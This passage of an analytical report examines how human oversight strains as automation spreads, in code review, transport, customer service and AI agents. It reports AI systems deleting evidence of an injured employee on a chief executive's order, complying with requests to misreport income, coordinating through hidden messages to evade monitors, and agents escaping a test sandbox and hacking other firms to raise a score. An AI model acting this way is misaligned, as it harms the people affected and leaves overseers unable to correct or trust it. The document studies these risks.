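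A pull request can wait for a reviewer, unlike a merging car. But when changes arrive faster than people can review them, the queue grows until the team slows down, reviews less carefully or bypasses human review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail. Bodkin's team expects the volume of AI's work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude.

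### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through this change. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

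To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with coworkers' output in the same months. They estimated that adoption increased output by about 50%. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once, so this method can't show whether AI caused it.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

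| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The amount of human review rose, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. Of the original 100, 39 received a human comment and 11 had no human review. Of the 310, about 65 received a human comment and 99 had no human review. People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

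The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may read code carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that they became careless. They also still paid attention to AI's work. After the target was set, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

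Data from public projects suggest that reviewers elsewhere are also giving each line of code less attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects by 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, on the code-sharing site GitHub. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines in pull requests that people reviewed had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate where the researchers detected AI use, and to 46% where they did not. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so the total number of comments may not have fallen.

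About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use still received a human review, the same as in early 2024. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### What a stable revert rate leaves open

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly even as human review declined. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and may mean that much of the earlier human review prevented few serious mistakes.

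An unchanged revert rate is only partly reassuring, because people revert a change only when they notice a problem. If the share of changes with defects rose by a third and the share of those defects that people noticed fell by a quarter, the revert rate would stay the same. Less review could cause both the rise in defects and the fall in detection.

Even at a steady rate, the number of bad changes can grow with output. Estimates by He and colleagues for April 2026 put reverts per developer at 1.4 times their earlier level, all pull requests at 1.8 times, and bug fixes at 2.6 times. Some of the fixes may have repaired old faults that developers finally had time for, and others may have repaired new faults in AI's code, but the researchers lacked the records to tell which.

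Reverts also miss slower kinds of damage. Code that works today may be hard to change next year, or contain a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a developer who has never read a change will find it harder to repair.

### How overseeing AI may wear down reviewers' skills

The calculations above assume that an hour of review is worth the same throughout the transition. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that its value falls because overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

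One argument is that someone using an agent has a task to finish and is also supposed to check the agent's plans, actions and results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. The agent keeps asking for permission, and the user begins to approve requests without much thought. Meanwhile, the user gets less practice at the work and knows less about its current state, so the next error is harder to catch. Developers often train models on human feedback, so tired overseers' poor judgments could also affect later systems.

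Bainbridge described much the same loss of skill in control-room operators. The human studies behind the newer argument support parts of it but don't test the whole sequence.

The most relevant evidence comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. Reviewers need these skills. But because the developers were learning something new, the result applies more to people who never acquire a skill, like Bainbridge's second generation of operators, than to experts who lose one.

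Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of their essays, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the study's finding of weaker brain connectivity, which they describe as initial evidence. These results are weak evidence about engineers whose job is to find a model's mistakes, because the essay writers let the model do the work.

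Mitchell's paper also draws on research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers supervising coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is direct evidence about oversight, but shortcuts can be a sensible way to save time and don't show that the developers had become less skilled. A stronger test would be to plant errors in code and compare how many the same reviewers found before and after several months of supervising agents.

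Some of the decline may be preventable. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people checked automated advice more thoroughly when they felt accountable for the decision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, making them pause at important steps and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. All of this takes time that a team with a growing queue may be reluctant to spend.

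### AI as the reviewer

One reply is that AI can do the reviewing too, and many developers already use it for this. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments under human control, and between 13% and 23% let it comment by itself. AI review also creates some work, since 89% checked whether AI's comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

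Claude reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it merges. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's earlier checks had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement.

The test doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers. About two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms there would have been. Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in code they wrote. Claude may be worse at finding errors in its own code, because the misunderstanding that caused an error could also make it look correct.

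AI review can save human time without being perfect if it sends the right cases to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, using rules for which answers a clinician should review. Two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. The amount of human review needed therefore depends on both how many errors a system makes and how well those errors can be singled out. The tests covered medical audits, so the percentages may not apply to code.

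Code is easier to check automatically than most professional work. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can verify software and that its errors show up quickly, whereas a qualified person has to assess legal work, and long-term plans have no known right answer. AI research includes both work that can be checked automatically and work that requires judgment. A test can show that an experiment's code runs correctly, but not that the experiment was worth running or that its result supports the conclusion. AI review may therefore reduce the need for people to check code well before it can replace their judgment about research.

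Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an aid but argue that it can't replace human understanding unless strong evidence shows it is adequate. The review software is also code that someone has to understand before relying on it.

### Would demand fall at full automation?

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so there is no direct evidence of how full automation affects oversight. The example of a software team suggests that people would have the most to review when AI does only the writing. If AI also reviewed changes reliably, people would no longer have to read each one, and the demand for human review could fall steeply.

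Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often over the past year, even on the most complex tasks. Claude has probably improved, but interventions would also become rarer if staff's judgment had weakened and they noticed fewer of its errors. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether a session succeeded, so a session could count as a success if both the user and Claude missed an error.

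Some researchers already describe losing track of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These individual accounts may not be typical, but they come from companies that still depend on people to approve AI's work.

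As in customer service, the shortfall in oversight can grow even while the need for it falls, and here lost skills can add to the shortfall. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 hours of competent review a week and has 80, so it is 20 hours short. If better AI cuts the need to 50 hours, but staff cuts and lost skills reduce the supply to 20, the shortfall rises to 30 hours. The laboratory would see fewer interventions and a shorter queue, and might conclude that oversight had become easier.

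Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. Companies may therefore keep or add researchers as long as some tasks depend on them. If AI then took over those tasks quickly, much of the capacity for oversight could be lost. A few people might be left to decide what to build, with fewer colleagues able to question or refuse their instructions.

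OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. It says it does not yet know how to reach full automation safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Before reaching that point, a laboratory could test whether its staff can still judge AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask a team to explain its work without AI's help, and that the laboratory pause any release that depends on work the team can't explain. If teams didn't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. If teams didn't understand 5% of their projects, a 99% chance would require 90 audits. The researchers have not yet tried the method at a leading laboratory, and they acknowledge that a first trial that finds no problems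 could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits were too weak to reveal that they didn't.

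## What the cases share, and when full automation is harder to oversee

Like AI research, most of the populations examined so far are only partly automated. The table shows what researchers and companies measured in each of the seven cases, and how much of the transition their data cover. Metros and air traffic control belong to one case but have separate rows because their evidence differs.

| Case | Measurements | Automated shares | Data at full automation | Bearing on the claim |
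|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging cars | Supervisors needed, calls missed | 0–100% calculated; 25%, 50% and 75% simulated | Calculated only | With connected cars, the calculation supports the head-count and fixed-staff versions, but simulated demand was still rising at 75%. Both contradict the per-machine version |
| Crashes in simulated traffic | Near-crashes, violations | 0–100% | Simulated only | Closest to the fixed-staff version, with no staff; results conflict |
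| Robotaxis | Assistants on duty, stops needing help | Low, exact share unknown | None | Leaves all three versions untested |
| Metros | Train spacing, delays, managers' accounts | Driven, mixed and driverless | Yes, on working lines | Weak support for the head-count version |
| Air traffic control | Controllers' workload, conflicts | 0% to about 90% in NASA's simulations | None from NASA | Mostly against the fixed-staff version; one study found most difficulty at 50% |
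| Warehouses | Injuries, waiting times, workers' reports | Sites with and without robots; simulated teams | Simulated only | Leaves all three versions untested |
| Customer service | Takeovers, ratings, operator time | About 2% at Taobao; 63% and 81% at T-Tech | None | Head count was falling between 63% and 81%; an earlier peak is untested |
| Software | Reviews, output, reverts | Up to about 90% of changes | None | Load per reviewer rose; later relief is untested |

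Nobody has published measurements of oversight demand in a real population from no automation to full automation, not even for the two metros that passed through every stage. The merging calculation tests the whole claim, but for a hypothetical service. Each field source tests only half of it. Taobao's experiment and the software company's records show that mixed work can strain the people who oversee it, and T-Tech's test, in a different population, shows that demand for people can fall late in the transition.

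The per-machine version of the claim has the least support. In the merging studies, the number of supervisors per car fell as automation spread, and robotaxis needed help at a steady rate per mile. The need for human oversight per machine did not rise and then fall in any of the cases.

### When a peak should appear

The count of encounters produces a peak only if mixed encounters take the most attention. This is likely if mixed encounters are harder to oversee than encounters between people, the machines can coordinate and so need little help with one another, and people are free to ignore the machines' rules. The last condition matters because an operator who could make everyone follow one procedure would remove much of what makes mixed encounters hard to oversee.

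The condition that mixed encounters are harder clearly holds for connected cars merging into human traffic, because only human drivers trigger calls for a supervisor. It also held at the Paris termini while staff still walked among driverless trains, and on ocean crossings where different aircraft needed different separation. It fails on the simulated Granada motorway, where mixed pairs of vehicles had fewer conflicts than pairs of human drivers. The robotaxi and warehouse data don't compare mixed encounters with unmixed ones.

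Coordination is easiest when a single organisation runs all the machines, as with driverless trains, warehouse robots and the ground software in NASA's simulations. Reid and colleagues sort systems of AI agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. With each step away from a single organisation, the deploying company controls less, and interactions between agents can cause failures that no company can correct alone. Rival robotaxi fleets would need at least agreed rules to meet the condition.

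On public roads and in customer service, people are free to ignore the machines' rules. Employers have much more influence over their workers. For example, RATP could divide its termini into zones, and Amazon could put a fence between its workers and its robots.

The condition about coordination and the condition about people's freedom tend to conflict. An organisation that controls every machine usually employs the people around them too, so it can train those people or keep them away from the machines. Where nobody can instruct the people, as on a public road, usually nobody controls all the machines either. Of the seven cases, only connected cars merging into human traffic clearly meet all three conditions, and only assuming that every automated car shares its plans. Large mid-transition peaks should therefore be less common than the count of meetings suggests.

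Full automation also seldom removes all the people involved. A city that automates every driver still has pedestrians, and a company that automates every support worker still has customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and later added a second AI agent as "CEO". Results improved in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system, which customers could easily manipulate, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Such problems, like automated cars' calls about debris, grow with the number of machines and can remove the peak in oversight difficulty at partial automation.

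### Failing fast, together and with nobody to take over

Even if machines need help less often as automation nears completion, full automation could be harder to oversee, partly because it can run faster. A process that includes people can't run faster than they work. If a clerk spends ten minutes approving each batch of 100 transactions, an error that someone notices after an hour has affected at most 600. Software that needs no approval and handles 1,000 transactions a minute could have repeated the error 60,000 times in that hour.

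Correlated failures are another reason full automation can be harder to oversee. If 1,000 machines each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, ten or more happen on the same day about once in nine million days. If they all have one shared cause, all 1,000 machines fail together on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days, though the average is still one a day. The San Francisco blackout was a mild example because most cars in the city still had drivers.

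When every machine fails, the amount of work left undone depends on how many people remain to take over. If a share p of the work is automated and each remaining worker can do 50% more in an emergency, people can absorb the loss as long as p is no more than one-third. Above that, the share of work left undone is p − ½(1−p), which is 25% when half the work is automated, 85% when nine-tenths is automated, and 100% at full automation. Workers who had lost their skills would leave more undone.

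Coordination between machines may reduce the need for people to intervene but still make oversight harder. Reid and colleagues list agents that evade monitoring by coordinating through hidden messages, and agents whose communication drifts until people can no longer read it. Someone overseeing such a population might notice few problems only because the problems had become harder to detect.

Regulation often assumes that someone is there to oversee the system. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act fit poorly with agents meant to run largely without people, and that occasional monitoring doesn't equip regulators to step in. The EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

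The metros show that these dangers don't follow from full automation alone. A driverless train in trouble can usually stop, and the control system holds back the trains behind it. The robotaxis in Wuhan also stopped, but they stopped in traffic. A fully automated population is much easier to oversee if stopping everything is safe.

### People who can refuse an order

Human staff also provide oversight that counts of interventions don't include. They can refuse an order, report it, or carry it out slowly enough for someone else to object.

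*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever instructs them and will break the law when that serves the person's interests. Such an agent would avoid offences likely to be caught, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, so a clean record would be little evidence that it obeys the law. The article warns that a government staffed largely by AI henchmen would be more prone to tyranny. Suing or prosecuting afterwards is a weak safeguard against this, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

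An article in Lawfare applies the argument to a hypothetical case from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a Navy commando unit to assassinate a political rival. Members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith called the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". An AI agent has no innate fear of punishment, so the threat wouldn't restrain it.

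Experiments with older models support the premise that machines refuse less often than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls or taxable income for them. They could earn more money if the agent lied, and some told it to cheat as much as possible. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of these instructions, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but someone would have to write one for each task.

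Delegating to a machine can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. When people reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they instead delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. An official who would hesitate to dictate an unlawful order to a subordinate might give a machine a goal it could reach only by breaking the law.

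Newer models can refuse, but in January 2026 they varied widely in how often they did. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at a fictional company. An employee discovered fraud, confronted the chief executive, then sent a message from the basement saying he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages. In ten runs per model, seven models always deleted evidence, four never did and five sometimes did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Some models may have recognised the scenario as a test, and Rivasseau did not test people in the same role.

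Eleven of the 16 models were completely consistent, which matters because a large organisation might use one model in many posts. Suppose an unlawful order needs five officials to carry it out, and each has a 40% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Replacing them one at a time with machines that always obey raises the chance to 2.6%, 6.4%, 16%, 40% and then 100%. Replacing the last two people removes most of the protection. But the order would fail if even one of the machines always refused.

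The 40% figure comes from an experiment with small payments, so it is not an estimate of how officials would behave. Real officials may also give in together under pressure, and a leader can replace those who refuse. The example shows only that a few independent people can be a strong check, and that many copies of one model effectively make a single decision.

*Law-Following AI* proposes that anyone deploying AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should first have to show that the agents refuse illegal orders. If such tests were reliable, an automated agency could be safer than a human one, since people sometimes obey illegal orders. But the automated agency would be less of a check on orders that are harmful but legal. A person can resign over such an order or tell a journalist, while an agent designed only to obey its instructions and the law would carry it out.

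### Gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from organisations to whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces human labour and thought. This can happen without anyone giving an unlawful order. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed citizens' work, and that incentive weakens if AI does the work instead.

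*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, argues that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own capital, and governments could tax AI's earnings. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and agree to prevent it. The author finds the convincing scenarios to be those that either involve misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or leave power with a few people. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes, and suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI might even be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

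Ownership may protect people less than these replies suggest. It depends on a state to enforce it, and people can keep formal authority after they lose real authority. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the monarch, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But British monarchs lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone.

The replies change who might benefit from losing human refusal, but they don't show that the loss is harmless for oversight. A small group that wants to seize power normally needs many people to cooperate, and obedient AI could remove that need. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats coups carried out with AI as a more worrying route to concentrated power than gradual change. The case for handing decisions to aligned AI also depends on human overseers first establishing that it is aligned, which is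 demanding work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and include feedback that strengthens the trend but none that slows it. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so serious conflict over automation could come long before automation is complete. California's freeway ban and China's pause in licensing driverless vehicles are small examples of such resistance.

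But Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms that will shape AI's future, and lock-in can make resistance harder. An organisation that has run for years without human staff can't quickly rehire them. Workers also have more influence while an employer still depends on them, so opposition is likely to be most effective well before full automation.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also replies that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. This is more convincing for visible problems, such as falling wages, than for the loss of people who might refuse an order. A government could replace most of its staff with obedient AI agents and work well for years, and the missing check would become apparent only when somebody gave an order that human staff would have refused.

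### How often people intervene and what a failure costs

Claims that full automation is easier to oversee are often about the number of interventions needed, and claims that it is harder are often about the harm done when oversight fails, so both can be true. The expected harm in a year is N × m × h, where N is the number of cases that need a person, m is the fraction that people miss, and h is the average harm from a missed case.

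Imagine a mixed population in which 10,000 cases a year need a person to intervene. People miss 1% of them, and each miss does one unit of harm, for a total of 100 units. After full automation, only 100 cases a year need a person. But the overseers are out of practice and miss 10% of them, and each miss does 100 units of harm because all the machines share the same fault. Expected harm is now 1,000 units, ten times what it was, even though the need for intervention has fallen by 99%.

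The next table combines the earlier examples. Routine demand is proportional to p(1−p), which assumes that only mixed encounters need attention. The other columns use the examples of workers who can do 50% more work in an emergency and of an unlawful order that must pass through five posts.

| Automated share | Routine demand, relative to its peak | Work left undone if all machines fail | Chance that an unlawful order succeeds |
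|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 64% | 0% | 3% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 6% |
| 60% | 96% | 40% | 16% |
| 80% | 64% | 70% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At full automation, routine demand is gone and both dangers are greatest. These figures follow from the chosen assumptions, and better design could change them. Running separate software on different groups of machines would make them less likely to all fail together, and agents that reliably refused illegal orders would bring the last column close to zero.

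Whether the need for oversight peaks partway through automation can therefore depend on whether an organisation limits the number of failures or the total harm they cause. The need may fall as automation nears completion if the organisation limits the number of failures. But if it limits total harm, the same population may need more attention at the end than in the middle, much of it spent on tests, emergency drills and preparation for failures that have not yet happened.

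## What this implies for the pace of deployment

If a partly automated population is the hardest to oversee, a slow transition prolongs the stage when oversight is hardest. Slowing deployment reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time to train supervisors or improve the machines.

### How exposure depends on speed

Let g(p) be the oversight shortfall at an automated share p, measured in missing supervisors, and let v be the amount by which the share rises each year. The population spends a time of dp/v passing from p to p + dp, so its total exposure over the transition is

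E = ∫ (g(p)/v) dp.

Exposure is measured in supervisor-years, so being ten supervisors short for six months adds five. If the shortfall depends only on the automated share of the population, halving the speed of deployment doubles the exposure, because the population spends twice as long at each share.

In the worked example of connected cars merging onto a highway, average demand peaks at about 33 supervisors when half the traffic is automated. If only 20 are available, demand exceeds supply when between 24% and 82% of traffic is automated, with an average shortfall of about nine supervisors. The cumulative shortfall is about 2 supervisor-years if deployment crosses that range in three months, and 54 if it takes six years.

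Suppose the company adds five supervisors a year. Capacity reaches peak demand after (33.3 − 20)/5 = 2.7 years, so the share should not reach 50% before then. The table shows exposure in supervisor-years at several constant speeds, counting from when the share passes 24%.

| Rise in automated share per year | Exposure if capacity stays at 20 | Exposure if capacity grows by 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
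| 40 points | 13 | 8 |
| 20 points | 26 | 10 |
| 10 points | 52 | 7 |
| 6 points | 86 | 0 |

Even with hiring, slowing from 40 to 20 points a year makes things worse, because the company is short of staff for longer and hires too few people in the extra time. Slowing to 10 points helps, and at 6 points hiring keeps up with demand throughout.

The pace doesn't have to be constant. The company could expand by 6 points a year until the share reached 37.5%, then speed up and reach 50% after 2.7 years without falling short of supervision. Beyond 50%, average demand for supervision declines and no longer limits the pace.

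These figures use the average number of busy supervisors, which understates the staff a company needs because calls bunch together. At the peak, a team of 33 would miss about 13% of calls. To miss only 1%, the company would need about 45 supervisors. If it started with 20 and hired five a year, it would take five years to reach that number.

Better machines can shorten the wait. If the team stayed at 20 but engineers reduced demand by 10% a year, peak demand would fall within the team's capacity after 4.8 years. With hiring as well, this would take about 1.6 years.

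The formula gives the same result for one missing supervisor over ten years as for ten missing over one year, though the second case may be far more dangerous. It also leaves out what people lose by waiting. If Waymo's crash figures are right, holding back its robotaxis allows some injuries that they would have prevented. Waiting can also reduce supervisory capacity, because the people who learned the work by hand eventually retire.

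### Stopping early or crossing quickly

A company or regulator can avoid the peak by stopping well short of it. In the merging example, a team of 20 could keep missed calls to 1% until the automated share reached about 14%. Stopping there makes most sense if the first machines bring most of the benefit. Wu and colleagues, for example, calculated that automating about 6% of cars could prevent stop-and-go waves. Alibaba's trial at Taobao also stayed at a low share, since the company gave its AI only routine problems.

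Slower deployment prolongs the period when machines mostly meet people, and each machine may need more supervision then than it would later. If one operator slows down, its rivals may also keep expanding. A freeze on new licences, like the one China imposed after the Wuhan stoppage, doesn't make the existing cars any less likely to fail together unless somebody fixes the cause during the freeze.

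Moving quickly through partial automation suits an operator that can't hire enough people for the peak in oversight work but has good evidence that the work decreases afterwards. Most of Nuremberg's U2 line switched to driverless trains in about three months, but only after its operator had run driverless and driven trains together for more than a year on the stretch shared with the U3.

Rushing to full automation is risky because full automation may be no easier to oversee. If two equally large rival fleets don't share their plans, for instance, average demand in the merging example keeps rising and reaches 67 supervisors at full automation. A company that had rushed to full automation with 20 supervisors would be 47 short, and demand would not fall later. Rushing depends on the peak argument more than any other strategy does, so the thin evidence for a peak is a strong reason not to rush.

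### Keeping people and machines apart

Separating automated systems from people lowers the peak demand for supervision. In the merging example, preventing 40% of the encounters that need supervision would cut the average peak from 33 supervisors to 20. Amazon's fences around its robot floors provide this separation, and they help whether or not demand would have peaked. The case for the reserved lanes that Shin and colleagues proposed for automated cars depends more directly on a peak, because the cars would move into mixed lanes once their share passed 30%.

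Software agents can't be physically fenced off, so separating them requires rules about what they can trade and with whom. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which AI agents deal with one another. Such an economy can be designed or can emerge by itself. Its permeability is how far it and the human economy can affect each other. Without deliberate action, Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge. At the extreme of permeability, agents would take part in existing markets.

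Speed is one of the main reasons given for a boundary between AI agents and the human economy. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people have to put safeguards in place beforehand. Automated trading is the usual explanation for the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy if the boundary were weak.

One possible safeguard is a special currency that agents could use freely among themselves, while regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money, perhaps with people overseeing the exchanges. People would then focus on these exchanges, which could be slower and less frequent than transactions among agents.

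Completely sealing the sandbox would defeat its purpose, because an agent that can't book a real hotel room is no use to a traveller. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some contact is unavoidable, and that insulation depends on how much economic activity passes through the sandbox. A boundary that works when a small share of activity is automated may therefore protect people much less when that share is large. No company can create the boundary alone, because its permeability depends on the choices of everyone who connects to the market.

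Boundaries can also fail outright. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Converting one site at a time

Metro operators usually convert one line at a time, which confines the mixed stage to part of the network. Suppose the merging example covered ten separate areas of equal size. Converting them all at once would take about 45 supervisors at the peak to miss no more than 1% of calls. Converting one at a time would take about nine, who could then move on to the next area. A team of 20 could convert three areas at once.

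This assumes that the areas are separate and that converted ones need almost no supervision. Trains can stay on their line, but cars drive from one district to the next, so a city couldn't keep its districts unmixed without closing roads to human drivers. Experience may also transfer only partly between sites. RATP still found mixed operation a big challenge on Line 4 after its experience with Line 1.

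Each conversion also removes people who could take over in an emergency. A company might convert nine of its ten warehouses without trouble, then have one software fault stop all nine, with only the tenth warehouse's staff available to help. Keeping different software at some sites would reduce that risk, but the company would have to maintain several systems.

Even if demand never peaks, converting one site at a time means that a mistake at the first site affects fewer people and that the operator can correct it before starting on the next.

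### Expanding only when capacity permits

A regulator could allow each expansion only after a company shows that it has enough capacity to supervise it. No one would need to know in advance where demand for supervision peaks, or whether it does. If demand keeps rising, the company would have to keep adding capacity, and if demand falls, it could expand faster.

But the test has to cover future demand, because in the merging example a team that misses almost no calls could soon miss many. A company should have to show that it could handle both the next increase and a surge like the one in the blackout example, even if that means having several times its usual staff available.

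Regulators also need figures they can trust, including the intervention rates that companies withheld from Senator Markey. Even with full disclosure, a staffing count would include people who were tired or out of practice. Unannounced drills would measure oversight better, because an examiner could plant a known number of faults and record how many the staff noticed and how quickly they responded.

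Anthropic has applied a voluntary version of this rule to its own development. In November 2026, it said it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by then. During the delay, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Such work makes a delay worthwhile, though the count doesn't show how serious the issues were. But a company that sets and judges its own test can relax it under commercial pressure.

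### Laws on supervising driverless vehicles

Several countries make supervision a condition of running driverless vehicles, but they differ in whether they specify how much.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must also be able to bring itself to a safe state. The law doesn't specify how many vehicles one person may supervise.

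In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that allow driverless taxis to use remote safety staff in approved areas, with at least one person for every three vehicles. At that ratio, 3,000 taxis in service would need 1,000 people, whereas Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of that size. A fixed ratio is easy to check and stops a company from having fewer staff per car as its fleet grows. But it doesn't adjust for how often the cars need help, and remote staff can't help cars that have lost their connection.

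California's 2018 regulations require a communication link between a driverless vehicle and a remote operator, but they don't set a minimum ratio of operators to vehicles. The state influences the pace of deployment more directly through its permits, which let it restrict where a fleet drives, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. It leaves much of the detail to later regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

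The United States may get federal rules on remote assistance too. After his inquiry, Markey asked the national road safety regulator to investigate the companies' practices and began work on a bill, Axios reported.

A ratio like China's implies that the need for supervision grows in proportion to the fleet rather than peaking. The German, Californian and British rules are based on the simpler idea that somebody must be responsible when a driverless vehicle gets into difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for concentrating on individual models and systems, although risks from AI agents also depend on the settings in which people use them. Vehicle approval can have the same weakness, because testing one car, or even each model, can't show whether a city could cope if hundreds of cars needed help at once.

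### Proposals to pace frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models are having a similar debate about speed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The open letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development across the industry. The signatories wanted the option of more time for security and oversight, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

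The blogger thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. He also quotes Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI, who asks, "Oversight might sound nice, but how does it solve the problem?" Soares's objection also applies to the exposure formula, because extra supervisors reduce harm only if they can correct the problems they notice.

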